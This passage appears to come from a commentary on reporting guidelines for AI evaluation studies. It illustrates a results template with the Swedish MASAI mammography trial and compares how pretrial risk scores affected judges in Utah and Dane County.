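The guidelines also include a template for stating results that names the people, the task, the form of AI access, the comparison, the outcome and the period. The MASAI result might be stated as follows: among Swedish women screened in 2021 and 2022, AI-supported reading with Transpara 1.7 led to 0.88 times as many interval cancers within about two years as standard double reading (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Applying the result to other countries, readers or versions of the AI would need more evidence.

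This is good practice, though the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the 33 guidelines are more reliable. The pretrial trials show why such precision matters. Risk scores broadly made judges more lenient in Utah, but in Dane County the same scores made judges stricter with people at high risk.
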